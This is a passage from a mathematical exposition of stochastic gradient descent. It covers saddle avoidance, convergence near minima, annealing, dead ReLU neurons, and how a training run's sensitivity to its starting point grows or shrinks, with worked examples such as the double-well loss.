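$$\theta_{n+1} = Q_n\Bigl(\theta_1 - \sum_{k=1}^n\frac{\gamma_k\xi_k}{Q_k}\Bigr).$$

Because the step sizes sum to infinity, $Q_n$ tends to infinity. The sum in the brackets converges to a random number $R$, so the run can approach the saddle only if $R$ equals $\theta_1$. If the noise terms are independent and each is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, $R$ has a continuous distribution, so it equals any given number with probability zero.

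If $h = 1$, the steps are $1/n$ and the run starts exactly on the saddle, then $R = \sum_k \xi_k/(k(k+1))$. The first term is $\pm\frac12$, and the remaining terms sum to at most $\frac12$ in absolute value. So, with probability one, the first draw determines the side on which the run leaves the saddle.

On a general loss, the growth factor changes from step to step and the saddle may belong to a curve or surface of saddles. Robin Pemantle proved in 1990 that stochastic approximation avoids saddles whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, a condition that fails when saddles are not isolated. Mertikopoulos and colleagues allow zero eigenvalues. They prove that, from any starting point, the probability of converging to a smooth connected set of strict saddles is zero, for steps proportional to $n^{-a}$ with any $0 < a \le 1$. Their assumptions on the noise $\xi$ are:

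- it has mean zero given the past and never exceeds a fixed bound;
- it pushes in every direction, in the sense that $\mathbb E[\max(\xi\cdot u,\,0)] \ge c$ for some $c>0$, every unit vector $u$ and every parameter value.

They also assume that the loss has as many derivatives as there are parameters, that its gradient is bounded and Lipschitz, that regions of low loss are bounded, and that the gradient is bounded away from zero far from the origin.

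The proof tracks the distance $E_n$ from the run to the surface of points that the gradient flow would carry to the saddles or keep near them. On average the flow multiplies $E_n$ by a factor greater than one, and each noise term disturbs it by an amount of order $\gamma_n$. For $a > \frac12$, the total noise after step $n$ has a standard deviation of order $n^{1/2-a}$, about $\sqrt n$ times the size of a single step. This noise can therefore push $E_n$ far enough from zero for the growth to dominate the noise. Pemantle's estimate shows that from any late step the run escapes for good with at least some fixed positive probability. If the run converged to the saddles with positive probability, the chance of escape would tend to zero along those runs, contradicting this bound.

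*Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation* (2010) proves that a one-dimensional process has probability zero of converging to a point if the average motion nearby does not lead towards it and the variance of the noise there stays above a positive constant. The average motion does not need to amplify the noise.

The requirement that noise push in every direction is strong. Mini-batch noise is a combination of the gradients on the individual examples, so a model with more parameters than examples always has directions without noise. Noise can also vanish at the saddle itself. Take two weights, the data values 1 and 3, and the loss $\frac12(y - w_1w_2)^2$ on example $y$. The point $(0,0)$ is a strict saddle with curvatures 2 and $-2$, but the gradient on each example is zero there, so a run that starts at $(0,0)$ never moves. A run that starts with $w_2 = -w_1$ keeps this relation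 at every step, because

$$w_1 \leftarrow \bigl(1 - \gamma_n(y + w_1^2)\bigr)w_1,$$

and $w_2$ shrinks by the same factor. With small enough Robbins-Monro steps, it converges to the saddle whatever the order of the data.

In this example, a random start makes up for the missing noise, because the sum $w_1 + w_2$ grows near the saddle unless it is exactly zero. Only starts on one line lead to $(0,0)$. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a general result for gradient descent without noise. With a constant step size below $1/L$, the set of starting points that lead to strict saddles has volume zero.

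If the Hessian at a saddle has no negative eigenvalue, it does not give a direction of escape. For example, the loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2$ has a zero Hessian at the origin. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, use a transformation that "blows up" the loss around such saddles to study whether gradient flow from generic starting points gets stuck there.

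Avoidance with probability one also doesn't bound how long SGD can stay near a saddle. With steps $1/n$ and a downward curvature of 0.01, a displacement from the saddle grows like $n^{0.01}$, which is a factor of 1.15 over a million steps, so the run would look as if it had converged.

### Near a minimum, and the cool-down experiment

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove convergence for steps $n^{-a}$ with $2/(q+2) < a \le 1$ when the noise has a bounded $q$-th moment for some $q \ge 2$. This range follows from Benaïm's condition. They also show that near a minimum $x^*$ with positive curvature in every direction, the mean-square distance $\mathbb E\|\theta_n - x^*\|^2$ is of order $n^{-a}$, averaged over runs that start near $x^*$ and stay there. For $a = 1$, this rate requires a step constant that is large enough for the curvature, as on the quadratic loss.

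This rate favours $1/n$ steps, but a run that uses them from the beginning progresses slowly. Mertikopoulos and colleagues therefore suggest constant steps for most of the run and a "cool-down" with $1/n$ steps at the end. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), starting cool-downs after epochs 70, 80, 90 and 95. The training loss ended lower than with constant steps in each case, and the accuracy on new images improved.

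The experiment covers one network and one data set, and the cool-down probably did not move the parameters far. The count $n$ restarted when the cool-down began, and with batches of 120 images, 30 epochs are 12,500 steps. The sum $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{12{,}500}$ is about 10, so the cool-down covered as much algorithmic time as ten constant steps. The gain came from reducing the noise near a point that the earlier phase had found.

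### How the limit depends on the start

The convergence and avoidance theorems hold from every starting point, but the limit can differ between starting points, and even between two runs from the same one. On a loss with several minima, the limit is random, and the starting point influences the probability of reaching each minimum. Benaïm's results give a criterion for which minima are possible limits. As *Phase transitions in non-linear urns with interacting types* (2020) explains, the process converges to a stable point with positive probability if that point's basin of attraction contains points that the process can approach arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times.

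Whether a run can reach another basin depends on the noise. With Gaussian noise, a single step can land anywhere, so a run has a positive probability of converging to any stable minimum from any start. Bounded noise can be too weak to move a run out of its basin. For example, the loss $\frac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has a maximum at 0 and a minimum at 1, and the slope between them reaches 0.385. Noise that never exceeds 0.3 in size cannot overcome this slope, so a run that starts at 1 with small enough steps converges to 1 with probability one.

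As the steps shrink, moving to another basin becomes less likely whatever the noise. Let $x^*$ be a minimum, and take a ball of radius $r$ around it in which the gradient never points away from $x^*$ on the downhill side, that is, $\nabla f(\theta)\cdot(\theta-x^*) \ge 0$. Suppose the mean square of the gradient estimate is at most $C$ in the ball. While the run is in the ball, expanding the square gives

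$$\mathbb E\bigl[\|\theta_{k+1}-x^*\|^2 \mid \mathcal F_k\bigr] \le \|\theta_k-x^*\|^2 + C\gamma_k^2.$$

Add to the squared distance the errors still to come, $C\sum_{j\ge k}\gamma_j^2$. The total is a non-negative supermartingale until the run leaves the ball. The probability that such a process ever reaches a level is at most its present value divided by that level, so

$$\mathbb P(\text{the run leaves the ball after step } n \mid \mathcal F_n) \le \frac{\|\theta_n-x^*\|^2 + C\sum_{k\ge n}\gamma_k^2}{r^2}.$$

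With steps $1/k$, $C = 1$ and $r = 1$, a run that is 0.1 from the minimum at step 1,000 has at most a 1.1% chance of ever leaving the ball. The distance contributes 1% to this bound, and all the remaining noise contributes 0.1%. If a run converges to $x^*$, both terms tend to zero, so the run eventually stays in one basin.

Most of the noise therefore enters early. With steps $1/k$, the first ten steps supply 94% of the variance of the accumulated noise $\sum_k\gamma_k\xi_k$. After that, the basin where SGD ends is often already determined.

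Mertikopoulos and colleagues use a similar bound to keep a run near the minimum where it started. They take steps proportional to $(n+m)^{-a}$, with the shift $m$ large enough to make the sum of the squared step sizes as small as desired. These small steps make the outcome depend more on the starting point, although they still satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions.

### Annealing and slower noise

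To reach a global minimum from any starting point, a method must keep enough noise to leave poor basins at any stage. Simulated annealing does this, and treats the strength of the noise as a temperature $T$. SGD takes about $1/\gamma$ steps per unit of algorithmic time, each with noise variance $\gamma^2\sigma^2$. Its noise variance per unit of time is therefore $\gamma\sigma^2$, which corresponds to $T = \gamma\sigma^2/2$.

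A run at temperature $T$ leaves a basin with walls of height $D$ at a rate of roughly $e^{-D/T}$. If the temperature falls like $T = c/\ln t$, this rate is $t^{-D/c}$. When $c \ge D$, the integral of the rate over all time is infinite, so the run is never trapped permanently. With SGD steps $1/n$, algorithmic time $t$ (the sum of the steps) is about $\ln n$. The temperature is proportional to the step size, so it falls like $e^{-t}$. The integral of the escape rate is then finite, and escapes become very unlikely late in the run.

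Saul Gelfand and Sanjoy Mitter proved in 1991 that SGD with extra noise can reach the global minimisers. Their method uses steps $A/k$ and adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $B/(k\ln\ln k)$ at each step. The variance from the SGD noise is of order $1/k^2$ and has a finite sum, but the variances of the added noise have an infinite sum. Under regularity conditions on the loss, if $B/A$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the loss, the iterates converge in probability to the set of global minimisers from any starting point.

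Convergence is slow because the temperature falls like $1/\ln\ln k$. Going from a million steps to a trillion lowers it by only about a fifth. Convergence is also only in probability, so individual runs may keep making increasingly rare excursions.

### Global minimisers of ReLU networks

For some networks, SGD provably fails to reach a global minimiser because of its initialisation. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a neuron that outputs $\max(0, w\cdot x + b)$ for the input $x$, with weights $w$ and bias $b$. If $w\cdot x + b$ is negative for every input in the data, the neuron outputs zero on every example, and the gradient with respect to $w$ and $b$ is also zero. SGD then leaves $w$ and $b$ unchanged, so the neuron stays inactive as long as its inputs do not change.

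In a deep network, a whole layer can be inactive in this way, and the output is then the same for every input. The layers before the inactive layer receive no gradient either, so its inputs never change and it stays inactive.

Narrow, deep networks are likely to start with an inactive layer. Suppose each layer has $w$ neurons, and all weights and biases are initialised independently, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The inputs to every layer after the first are non-negative, so a neuron there is inactive if its $w$ weights and its bias are all negative. The whole layer is therefore inactive with probability at least $2^{-w(w+1)}$. For $w = 2$ this is $1/64$, and among 200 such layers at least one is inactive with probability above 95%.

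Patrick Cheridito, Arnulf Jentzen and Florian Rossmannek used this effect to prove, in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2021), that SGD on ReLU networks fails to converge to the best possible approximation if the depth grows much faster than the width and the number of random initialisations does not grow fast enough. More initialisations help because each is another chance to start without an inactive layer, but no choice of step sizes helps a run that has one.

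A similar problem affects networks with a single hidden layer, but it removes only some of the neurons. If the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the weight and bias start as independent standard normal numbers, a neuron has probability $\frac38$ of being inactive on all inputs. In a layer of 20 neurons, the probability that at least one is inactive is 99.99%. If 20 active neurons can achieve a strictly lower loss than 19, a run that starts with an inactive neuron cannot reach the global minimum. Jentzen and Adrian Riekert proved in 2024 that, for shallow ReLU networks with squared error, SGD and several of its variants, including Adam, fail with high probability to converge to a global minimiser. They note that the runs may still find local minima with nearly the same loss.

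## How a small perturbation grows or shrinks along a run

Whether the starting point affects the end of a run depends on whether small differences grow or shrink along the way. If two runs start a tiny distance apart and use the same noise, each step stretches or shrinks the displacement between them by an amount that depends only on the step size and the local curvature of the loss, so we can use calculus to track it over the whole run.

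### The sensitivity matrix

Let $\ell_k$ be the loss on the mini-batch drawn at step $k$, so that $g_k = \nabla\ell_k(\theta_k)$, and let $H_k$ be the Hessian of $\ell_k$ at $\theta_k$. Hold the batches fixed and differentiate $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma_k\nabla\ell_k(\theta_k)$ with respect to the start. By the chain rule, each step multiplies the derivative so far by $I - \gamma_kH_k$. Hence

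$$J_n = \frac{\partial\theta_{n+1}}{\partial\theta_1} = (I-\gamma_nH_n)\cdots(I-\gamma_2H_2)(I-\gamma_1H_1).$$

If a second run starts at $\theta_1 + v$ with $v$ small, the two runs are about $J_nv$ apart after $n$ steps, where $J_n$ is the sensitivity matrix. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, describe how a run maps a small ball of starting points to an ellipsoid. The lengths of the ellipsoid's axes relative to the ball are the singular values of $J_n$. The largest singular value is the norm $\|J_n\|$, the greatest factor by which the run stretches any small displacement.

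Noise that does not depend on the parameters disappears when we differentiate, as it did on the quadratic loss. Part of mini-batch noise remains because each batch loss has its own curvature, so $H_k$ equals $\nabla^2f(\theta_k)$ only on average.

The order of the factors matters. Suppose one batch has loss $\frac12x^2$, another has loss $\frac14(x+y)^2$, and the step size is 1. If the $\frac12x^2$ batch comes first, its step reduces a displacement of $(1,0)$ to zero. If it comes second, the other batch's step changes the displacement to $(\frac12,-\frac12)$, and the $\frac12x^2$ step then reduces it to $(0,-\frac12)$.

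For a model with a million parameters, $J_n$ has $10^{12}$ entries. Following a single displacement takes much less computation, since each step needs only the product of the batch Hessian with one vector.

### Positive curvature

Suppose that all eigenvalues of every $H_k$ lie between $\mu > 0$ and $L$, and that $\gamma_k \le 1/L$. The eigenvalues of $I-\gamma_kH_k$ then lie between 0 and $1-\gamma_k\mu$, so

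$$\|J_n\| \le \prod_{k=1}^n(1-\gamma_k\mu) \le e^{-\mu\tau_n}.$$

The step sizes have an infinite sum, so the algorithmic time $\tau_n$ tends to infinity and the sensitivity to initialisation tends to zero. An algorithmic time of $4.6/\mu$ is enough to shrink every displacement a hundredfold.

If each batch loss has this curvature everywhere, the same bound holds for two runs any distance apart. The gap between them after a step is exactly $I-\gamma_k\bar H_k$ times the gap before it, where $\bar H_k$ is the average of the batch Hessian along the line segment that joins the two runs. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, list the resulting factors per step. For batch losses whose gradients have Lipschitz constant $\beta$, one step of size $\gamma$ multiplies the gap by at most

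- $1+\gamma\beta$ in general;
- 1 if the loss is convex and $\gamma \le 2/\beta$;
- $1-\gamma\mu$ if the loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ and $\gamma \le 1/\beta$.

In practice the curvature of a single batch is often zero in most directions. In linear regression with one example per batch, the Hessian is $xx^\top$, where $x$ is the input vector, and it leaves every displacement perpendicular to $x$ unchanged. It is enough, however, for the full loss to have curvature at least $\mu$ along the run. If $\|H_n\| \le L$ and $v_n$ is the displacement before step $n$, averaging over the draw gives

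$$\mathbb E\bigl[\|v_{n+1}\|^2 \mid \mathcal F_n\bigr] \le (1 - 2\mu\gamma_n + L^2\gamma_n^2)\,\|v_n\|^2.$$

This is the inequality from the Robbins-Siegmund proof for strongly convex losses, without the additive error. So $v_n$ tends to zero almost surely under the Robbins-Monro conditions.

The start is only one of the things that a user might vary. Iutzeler, Pauwels and Vaiter (2024), in *Derivatives of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, let the loss itself depend on a parameter $s$, such as the strength of a penalty. Differentiating the recursion with respect to $s$ gives

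$$D_{k+1} = (I-\gamma_kH_k)D_k - \gamma_kB_k,$$

where $D_k$ is the derivative of $\theta_k$ and $B_k$ is the derivative of the batch gradient with respect to $s$. The factor $I-\gamma_kH_k$ is the one in $J_n$, but $B_k$ adds a new contribution at every step. For strongly convex losses and steps that shrink to zero with an infinite sum, they prove that $D_k$ converges in mean square to the derivative of the minimiser. With suitable steps of order $1/k$, the mean-square error is of order $(\ln k)^2/k$.

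The data 1, 2 and 6 show how sensitivity to the data differs from sensitivity to the starting point. If we shift all three numbers by $s$, then $B_k = -1$, and $D_k$ rises from 0 to 1 because the minimiser moves by $s$. In the same run, the derivative with respect to the starting point falls to 0.

### Flat directions

On the loss $f(x,y) = \frac12x^2$, the gradient has no component along $y$, and

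$$J_n = \begin{pmatrix}\prod_{k\le n}(1-\gamma_k) & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry 1 means that a displacement along $y$ survives unchanged forever, whatever the step sizes.

Belrose and Scherlis use the singular value 1 to count the directions in which training has an effect. For gradient flow on a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, the sensitivity matrix at time $\tau$ is $J = e^{-H\tau}$, so $J-I$ has the same rank as $H$. For the loss above, both ranks are 1. The rank of $J-I$ still makes sense when the curvature changes along the run, unlike the rank of the Hessian.

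The full loss can also be flat when the batch losses are not. Suppose each batch has loss $\frac12y^2$ or $-\frac12y^2$ with equal probability, so that the full loss is zero, and the steps are $1/(k+1)$. Then $J_n$, a product of factors $1\pm1/(k+1)$, is a martingale with expected value 1. It converges almost surely to a random positive number with standard deviation 0.92. A typical run therefore magnifies or shrinks the initial displacement somewhat without removing it.

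The finite sum of squares limits this effect. If the batch curvatures $h_k$ along one direction are independent with mean $h$, then

$$\ln\prod_{k\le n}(1-\gamma_kh_k) = -h\tau_n - \sum_{k\le n}\gamma_k(h_k-h) - \tfrac12\sum_{k\le n}\gamma_k^2h_k^2 - \cdots$$

for small steps and bounded $h_k$. Under the Robbins-Monro conditions the sums on the right converge. Variation between batches thus multiplies the sensitivity by a random constant and leaves the rate $e^{-h\tau_n}$ unchanged.

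### Negative curvature

Near a maximum, or along a downward direction of a saddle, with curvature $-\lambda$, each step multiplies a displacement by $1+\gamma_k\lambda$. The product of these factors is at most $e^{\lambda\tau_n}$. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, it is also at least a positive constant times $e^{\lambda\tau_n}$.

With steps $a/n$, a small displacement grows by a factor of order $n^{a\lambda}$ over $n$ steps. When $a\lambda = 1$, the factor is exactly $n+1$, so a displacement of one millionth takes about a million steps to reach size 1. With a constant step of $0.1/\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.1, and the same growth takes 145 steps.

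If a run converged to a saddle, it would stay in a region of negative curvature forever, and its sensitivity to initialisation would grow without limit. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, expect the derivative with respect to a training example's weight to diverge in the same way. If a run passes near a saddle and then leaves, its sensitivity grows there by only a finite amount.

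### A manifold of minimisers

In models with more parameters than the data can determine, the minimisers often form a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the point where the gradient flow from $x$ ends. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, show that at a point on the manifold, the derivative of $\Phi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions tangent to the manifold. A small move along the manifold therefore leads to a neighbouring minimiser, where the flow stays, while the flow undoes a small perpendicular move to first order.

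Away from the manifold, a displacement along the gradient has no effect on the limit, because it only moves the start to another point of the same flow line. Displacements across the flow lines can shrink or grow on the way. The loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$ allows an exact calculation. Its gradient flow keeps $c = w_1^2-w_2^2$ constant, so each value of $c$ labels a flow line. At a point $w$, a small displacement of length $\delta$ across the flow changes $c$ by $2\|w\|\delta$. Since $c$ is the same at both ends of the flow line,

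$$\frac{\text{displacement of the limit}}{\text{displacement of the start}} = \frac{\|w_{\text{start}}\|}{\|w_{\text{end}}\|}.$$

The flow lines from $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(3,3)$ both end at $(1,1)$. A small displacement perpendicular to the flow shrinks by a factor of ten along the first line and grows by a factor of three along the second.

SGD with noise generally has a different limit from the gradient flow, but its late factors behave similarly. At a point where every batch loss is at its minimum, $I-\gamma_kH_k$ leaves displacements along the manifold unchanged. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) gives at least $D-qN$ such directions for a model with $D$ parameters that fits $N$ examples with $q$ outputs each. A model with a million parameters that fits 50,000 images with ten outputs each therefore has at least 500,000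 of them.

### A shove in the middle of a run

Suppose we displace the parameters by a small vector $v$ just after step $k$ and then continue with the same data. After step $n$, the displacement is

$$(I-\gamma_nH_n)\cdots(I-\gamma_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,v,$$

so only the factors after the shove matter. Near a minimum with curvature $h$ and steps $a/n$, the shove shrinks by a factor of about $(k/n)^{ah}$. Late shoves count most there, because the run has less algorithmic time left to undo them. Near a maximum with curvature $-\lambda$, the shove grows by about $(n/k)^{a\lambda}$, and early shoves count most.

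The table gives the factor on a shove after a million steps.

| Shove after step | Positive curvature, $ah=1$ | Flat | Negative curvature, $a\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 1 | 91,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Hardt and colleagues use these factors to bound how much a trained model depends on any one of its $N$ training examples. They compare two runs whose data sets differ in one example and which draw the same positions in the data at every step. Step $k$ draws the differing example with probability $1/N$. If no gradient is longer than $G$, that draw adds at most $2\gamma_kG$ to the distance between the runs.

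For strongly convex losses with steps $1/(\mu k)$, a perturbation of length $2G/(\mu k)$ at step $k$ shrinks by the factor $k/n$ by step $n$, so every step contributes equally. Apart from an initial phase, which is treated separately, the expected gap is at most $2G/(\mu N)$ for any run length. For losses that are only convex, perturbations need not shrink, and the bound is $2G\tau_n/N$, which grows with the algorithmic time $\tau_n$.

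Without convexity, Hardt and colleagues allow every step to expand the gap by the largest possible factor. For steps of at most $c/k$ and runs that still agree after step $t$, the expected gap is then at most

$$\frac{2G}{\beta(N-1)}\Bigl(\frac nt\Bigr)^{\beta c}.$$

The differing example usually first appears late in the run, when the steps are already small, which keeps $n/t$ moderate. In the worst case, the runs stay in regions of strong negative curvature and each perturbation points in the direction of fastest growth. *Stability of SGD* (2021) constructs a smooth non-convex loss to investigate how tight the bound is.

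Mlodozeniec and colleagues apply the same idea to the removal of a training example. They differentiate the run with respect to the example's weight in the loss. The derivative $r$ follows the recursion for $J_n$, plus a shove proportional to the example's gradient whenever the example comes up. Under the Robbins-Monro conditions and several assumptions about the loss, for runs that converge to local minima, $r$ converges almost surely to the set of values

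$$H^+\nabla\ell(\theta^*) + \text{a vector in the flat directions of } H.$$

Here $\theta^*$ is a local minimum, $H$ is the Hessian there, $H^+$ is its inverse on the directions with non-zero curvature, and $\ell$ is the loss on the example. The first term is the influence function, a classical formula from robust statistics. The second depends on the history of the run, because perturbations along flat directions do not shrink. If the example's gradient at the minimum had a component along a flat direction, their sum would diverge, as the sum of the step sizes does, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that it has none.

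### The Lyapunov exponent needs the right clock

The usual way to summarise sensitivity in the theory of dynamical systems is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a small displacement $v$ grows or shrinks:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln\|J_nv\|.$$

Different directions can have different exponents. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) explains that a generic displacement has some component along the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent determines how the displacement behaves late in the run. Chemnitz and colleagues define the exponent for SGD with a constant step size at a minimum that all batches share. In this setting the factors $I-\gamma H_k$ are independent random matrices with the same distribution, and a theorem of Furstenberg and Kesten implies that the exponent exists and is the same for almost every run.

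With vanishing steps, this exponent is always zero if the Hessians are bounded. Let $\|H_k\|\le L$, and start counting at a step $m$ after which $\gamma_kL\le\frac12$. Each later step changes the length of a displacement by a factor between $1-\gamma_kL$ and $1+\gamma_kL$, so

$$\left|\ln\frac{\|v_{n+1}\|}{\|v_m\|}\right| \le 2L\sum_{k=m}^n\gamma_k.$$

As the step sizes tend to zero, so does the logarithm of the factor by which each step scales a perturbation. The average of these logarithms over $n$ steps therefore also tends to zero, even when the perturbation shrinks or grows strongly. With steps $0.5/k$, for example, a million steps shrink a perturbation by a factor of about 1,800 at curvature 1 and magnify it by a factor of about 1,100 at curvature $-1$. The average logarithms per step are about $-0.0000075$ and $0.000007$ respectively.

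Dividing by algorithmic time instead gives a meaningful rate:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1{\tau_n}\ln\|J_nv\|.$$

In the example with steps $0.5/k$, the two ratios after a million steps are $-1.04$ and $0.98$, close to their limits of $-1$ and $1$. For a run that converges to a minimum, the exponents per unit of algorithmic time are the negatives of the Hessian's eigenvalues at that minimum. A generic displacement shrinks at a rate given by the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is zero, the displacement does not shrink exponentially.

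An exponent defined as a limit contains no information about growth early in the run. A finite-time exponent does, because it averages over a fixed stretch. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) describes how to compute Lyapunov exponents for a differential equation by solving it together with its variational equation, its linearisation along the trajectory. For the gradient flow, the variational equation is

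$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\nabla^2f(\theta(t))\,v.$$

This is the small-step limit of the recursion for $v_n$.

### The double well

In the limit of small steps and negligible noise, SGD on the earlier loss $f(x) = \frac14(x^2-1)^2$, with its minima at $-1$ and 1, follows the gradient flow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x-x^3.$$

Let $J$ be the derivative of $x$ at time $t$ with respect to the start $x_0$. The variational equation is $dJ/dt = (1-3x^2)J$. The speed $x-x^3$ satisfies the same equation, since its derivative with respect to $t$ is $(1-3x^2)(x-x^3)$. The two are therefore proportional, and because $J=1$ at the start,

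$$J = \frac{x-x^3}{x_0-x_0^3}.$$

In one dimension, the sensitivity at any moment is the current speed divided by the initial speed. In higher dimensions, the flow turns a small displacement along the initial gradient into one along the current gradient, scaled by the ratio of the current gradient norm to the initial one.

A run that starts at $x_0 = 0.01$ has an initial speed of about 0.01. Its speed is highest, at 0.385, when it reaches $x = 1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ at time 4.26, so $J$ peaks there at about 38.5. After that the curvature is positive, and $J$ falls back to 1 at about time 6.9 and to 0.002 at time 10. With steps $1/(n+100)$, time 4.26 is about 7,000 steps and time 10 is about 2.2 million.

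The finite-time exponent up to the peak is $\ln(38.5)/4.26\approx0.86$. The limiting exponent is $-2$ because the curvature at the minimum is 2, and the peak doesn't affect it.

By symmetry, $J$ also tends to zero for the run from $-0.01$, yet the two runs end 2 apart.

There is no contradiction, because the map from start to end point is constant on each side of 0 and jumps at 0. At any finite time the map is smooth, and the gap between two runs is the integral of $J$ over the starting points between theirs. As time passes, $J$ concentrates near 0. At time 10 it is about 22,000 at $x_0=0$ and exceeds 1 only for starting points within 0.0013 of 0, but its average between $-0.01$ and 0.01 is almost 100.

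The same holds for SGD on any loss with a Lipschitz gradient. If a run converges to a minimum with positive curvature in every direction and the batch Hessians are bounded, then $J_n$ tends to zero under the Robbins-Monro conditions. The factors from before the run nears the minimum multiply to a finite matrix, and the later factors shrink that product to zero. So $J_n$ can tend to zero even when the end point depends on the start.

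### Noise moves the ridge

Suppose two runs on a noisy double well start from $-0.01$ and 0.01 and receive the same noise. If the steps are small enough, each step maps larger values of $x$ to larger values, so the runs never change order. Each noise sequence therefore has a threshold above which starts lead to 1 and below which they lead to $-1$. Near the maximum the loss is almost quadratic, and the threshold is approximately the random number $R$ from the earlier calculation for a strict saddle.

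Suppose the threshold is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The two runs end in different wells if the threshold falls between $-0.01$ and 0.01, which happens with probability 8%. If the runs had independent noise, the probability would be about 50%. In this example the noise affects the end point far more than a change of 0.02 in the start does, but the influence of the start doesn't vanish, even though $J_n$ tends to zero in almost every run.

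Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, treat the expected distance under the same noise as a lower bound on the distance under independent noise. For squared distances there is an exact formula. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the end points of two runs with the same noise, and let $Y'$ be a copy of $Y$ from independent noise. Then

$$\mathbb E\|X-Y'\|^2 = \mathbb E\|X-Y\|^2 + 2\bigl(\mathbb E[X\cdot Y]-\mathbb E X\cdot\mathbb E Y\bigr).$$

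The bound holds exactly when the last bracket, the total covariance of the two end points, is not negative. This is usually the case when the starting points are close enough together, because the two runs then mostly end in the same place.

### Where linearisation fails

On a quadratic loss, $J_nv$ is the exact gap between two runs, however large $v$ is. On other losses the curvature varies. If $M$ is the Lipschitz constant of the batch Hessian, step $k$ adds an error of at most $\frac12\gamma_kM\|\delta_k\|^2$ to the linear prediction $J_nv$, where $\delta_k$ is the true gap. Later factors of $J_n$ then stretch or shrink this error as they do any other displacement. The prediction fails once the gap is so large that the curvature differs clearly between the two runs.

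In the double well, when a run started at 0.010 reaches 0.577, the linear approximation predicts a gap of 0.0385 to a run started at 0.011, and the true gap is 0.0366. For a run started at $-0.01$ instead, the approximation predicts a position of $-0.19$ at that moment, but the true position is $-0.577$. At time 10, the predicted gap between the runs from 0.010 and $-0.01$ is 0.00004, and the true gap is 2. In this example, the approximation is accurate only when the displacement is much smaller than the distance from the start to the ridge at 0.

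Removing a training example can also be too large a change for the influence function to predict accurately. In the data 1, 2 and 6, it predicts that removing the 6 moves the minimiser from 3 to 2, but the minimiser moves to 1.5, the mean of the remaining numbers.

A linear prediction holds for larger shifts in some directions than in others. Belrose and Scherlis tested this on a small network by shifting the initial parameters and retraining. The prediction held for shifts of every size up to 1,000 along a direction that training left almost unchanged, but broke down between sizes 0.1 and 1 along the direction that training magnified most. Kwok and colleagues use a linear model of training to derive that the gap between perturbed and unperturbed runs grows exponentially, but they find no such growth in their image classifier.

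Sensitivity to initialisation can be measured without derivatives as the share of starts for which a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the final state. In the double well with starts spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, this share is $\varepsilon$, so a perturbation of 0.01 can change the final state for 1% of starts. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) states that, in general, the share is proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the basins have smooth boundaries.

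A start is uncertain if a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ could move it into another basin of attraction. When the boundary between basins is fractal, the share of uncertain starts shrinks more slowly with $\varepsilon$ than it does for a smooth boundary. It shrinks like $\varepsilon^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$, and *Basin entropy* (2016) explains that $\alpha$ is the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the boundary. With $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the share takes a perturbation about 1,000 times smaller.

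### What convergence gives without curvature

The gap between two runs that converge to the same unique minimiser shrinks to zero, even if they see different data. This follows without differentiating the iterates with respect to the starting point. How fast the gap closes depends on the curvature and the noise. In the three-number example with steps $1/n$, two runs with the same draws coincide after one step, but with independent draws their gap still has a standard deviation of 0.03 after 10,000 steps.

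Convergence alone does not make the sensitivity matrix vanish. For example, gradient descent without noise on $x^4$, with steps $1/k$ from $x_1 = 0.4$, gives iterates 0.4, 0.144, 0.138 and so on, which decrease to 0. We can change the loss so that its slope keeps the same value at each iterate but has zero derivative there, and rises smoothly between iterates. To the right of 0.4 the slope is constant, and to the left of 0 the loss is the mirror image. The iterates are unchanged, but the sensitivity matrix stays equal to 1 because the second derivative is zero at every iterate.

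The new loss is convex, has a Lipschitz gradient and a continuous second derivative, and is minimised only at 0. Gradient descent converges to 0 from every start. The run from 0.4 visits the same points as before, but the curvature at each of them is now zero, so every factor $1-\gamma_kf''(x_k)$ equals 1 and the sensitivity at this start is $J_n = 1$ for every $n$.

A second run that starts a small distance $\delta$ away still converges to 0. The gap between the two runs begins to shrink noticeably only once the steps are about as short as $\delta$, so a smaller initial gap starts to shrink later. The derivative describes the limit $\delta \to 0$ at a fixed iteration, where the gap has not yet begun to shrink.

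## Training with steps that do not vanish

The Robbins-Monro conditions concern infinitely many steps, but every training run is finite. Any finite schedule has continuations that satisfy the conditions and others that violate them, so the convergence theorems guarantee nothing definite about a run that stops after a million steps. Practitioners often keep the step size constant for long stretches and lower it only late in training. The natural model of such a stretch is SGD with a constant step $\gamma$, continued indefinitely. Its long-run behaviour depends on whether the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum.

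### A distribution instead of a limit

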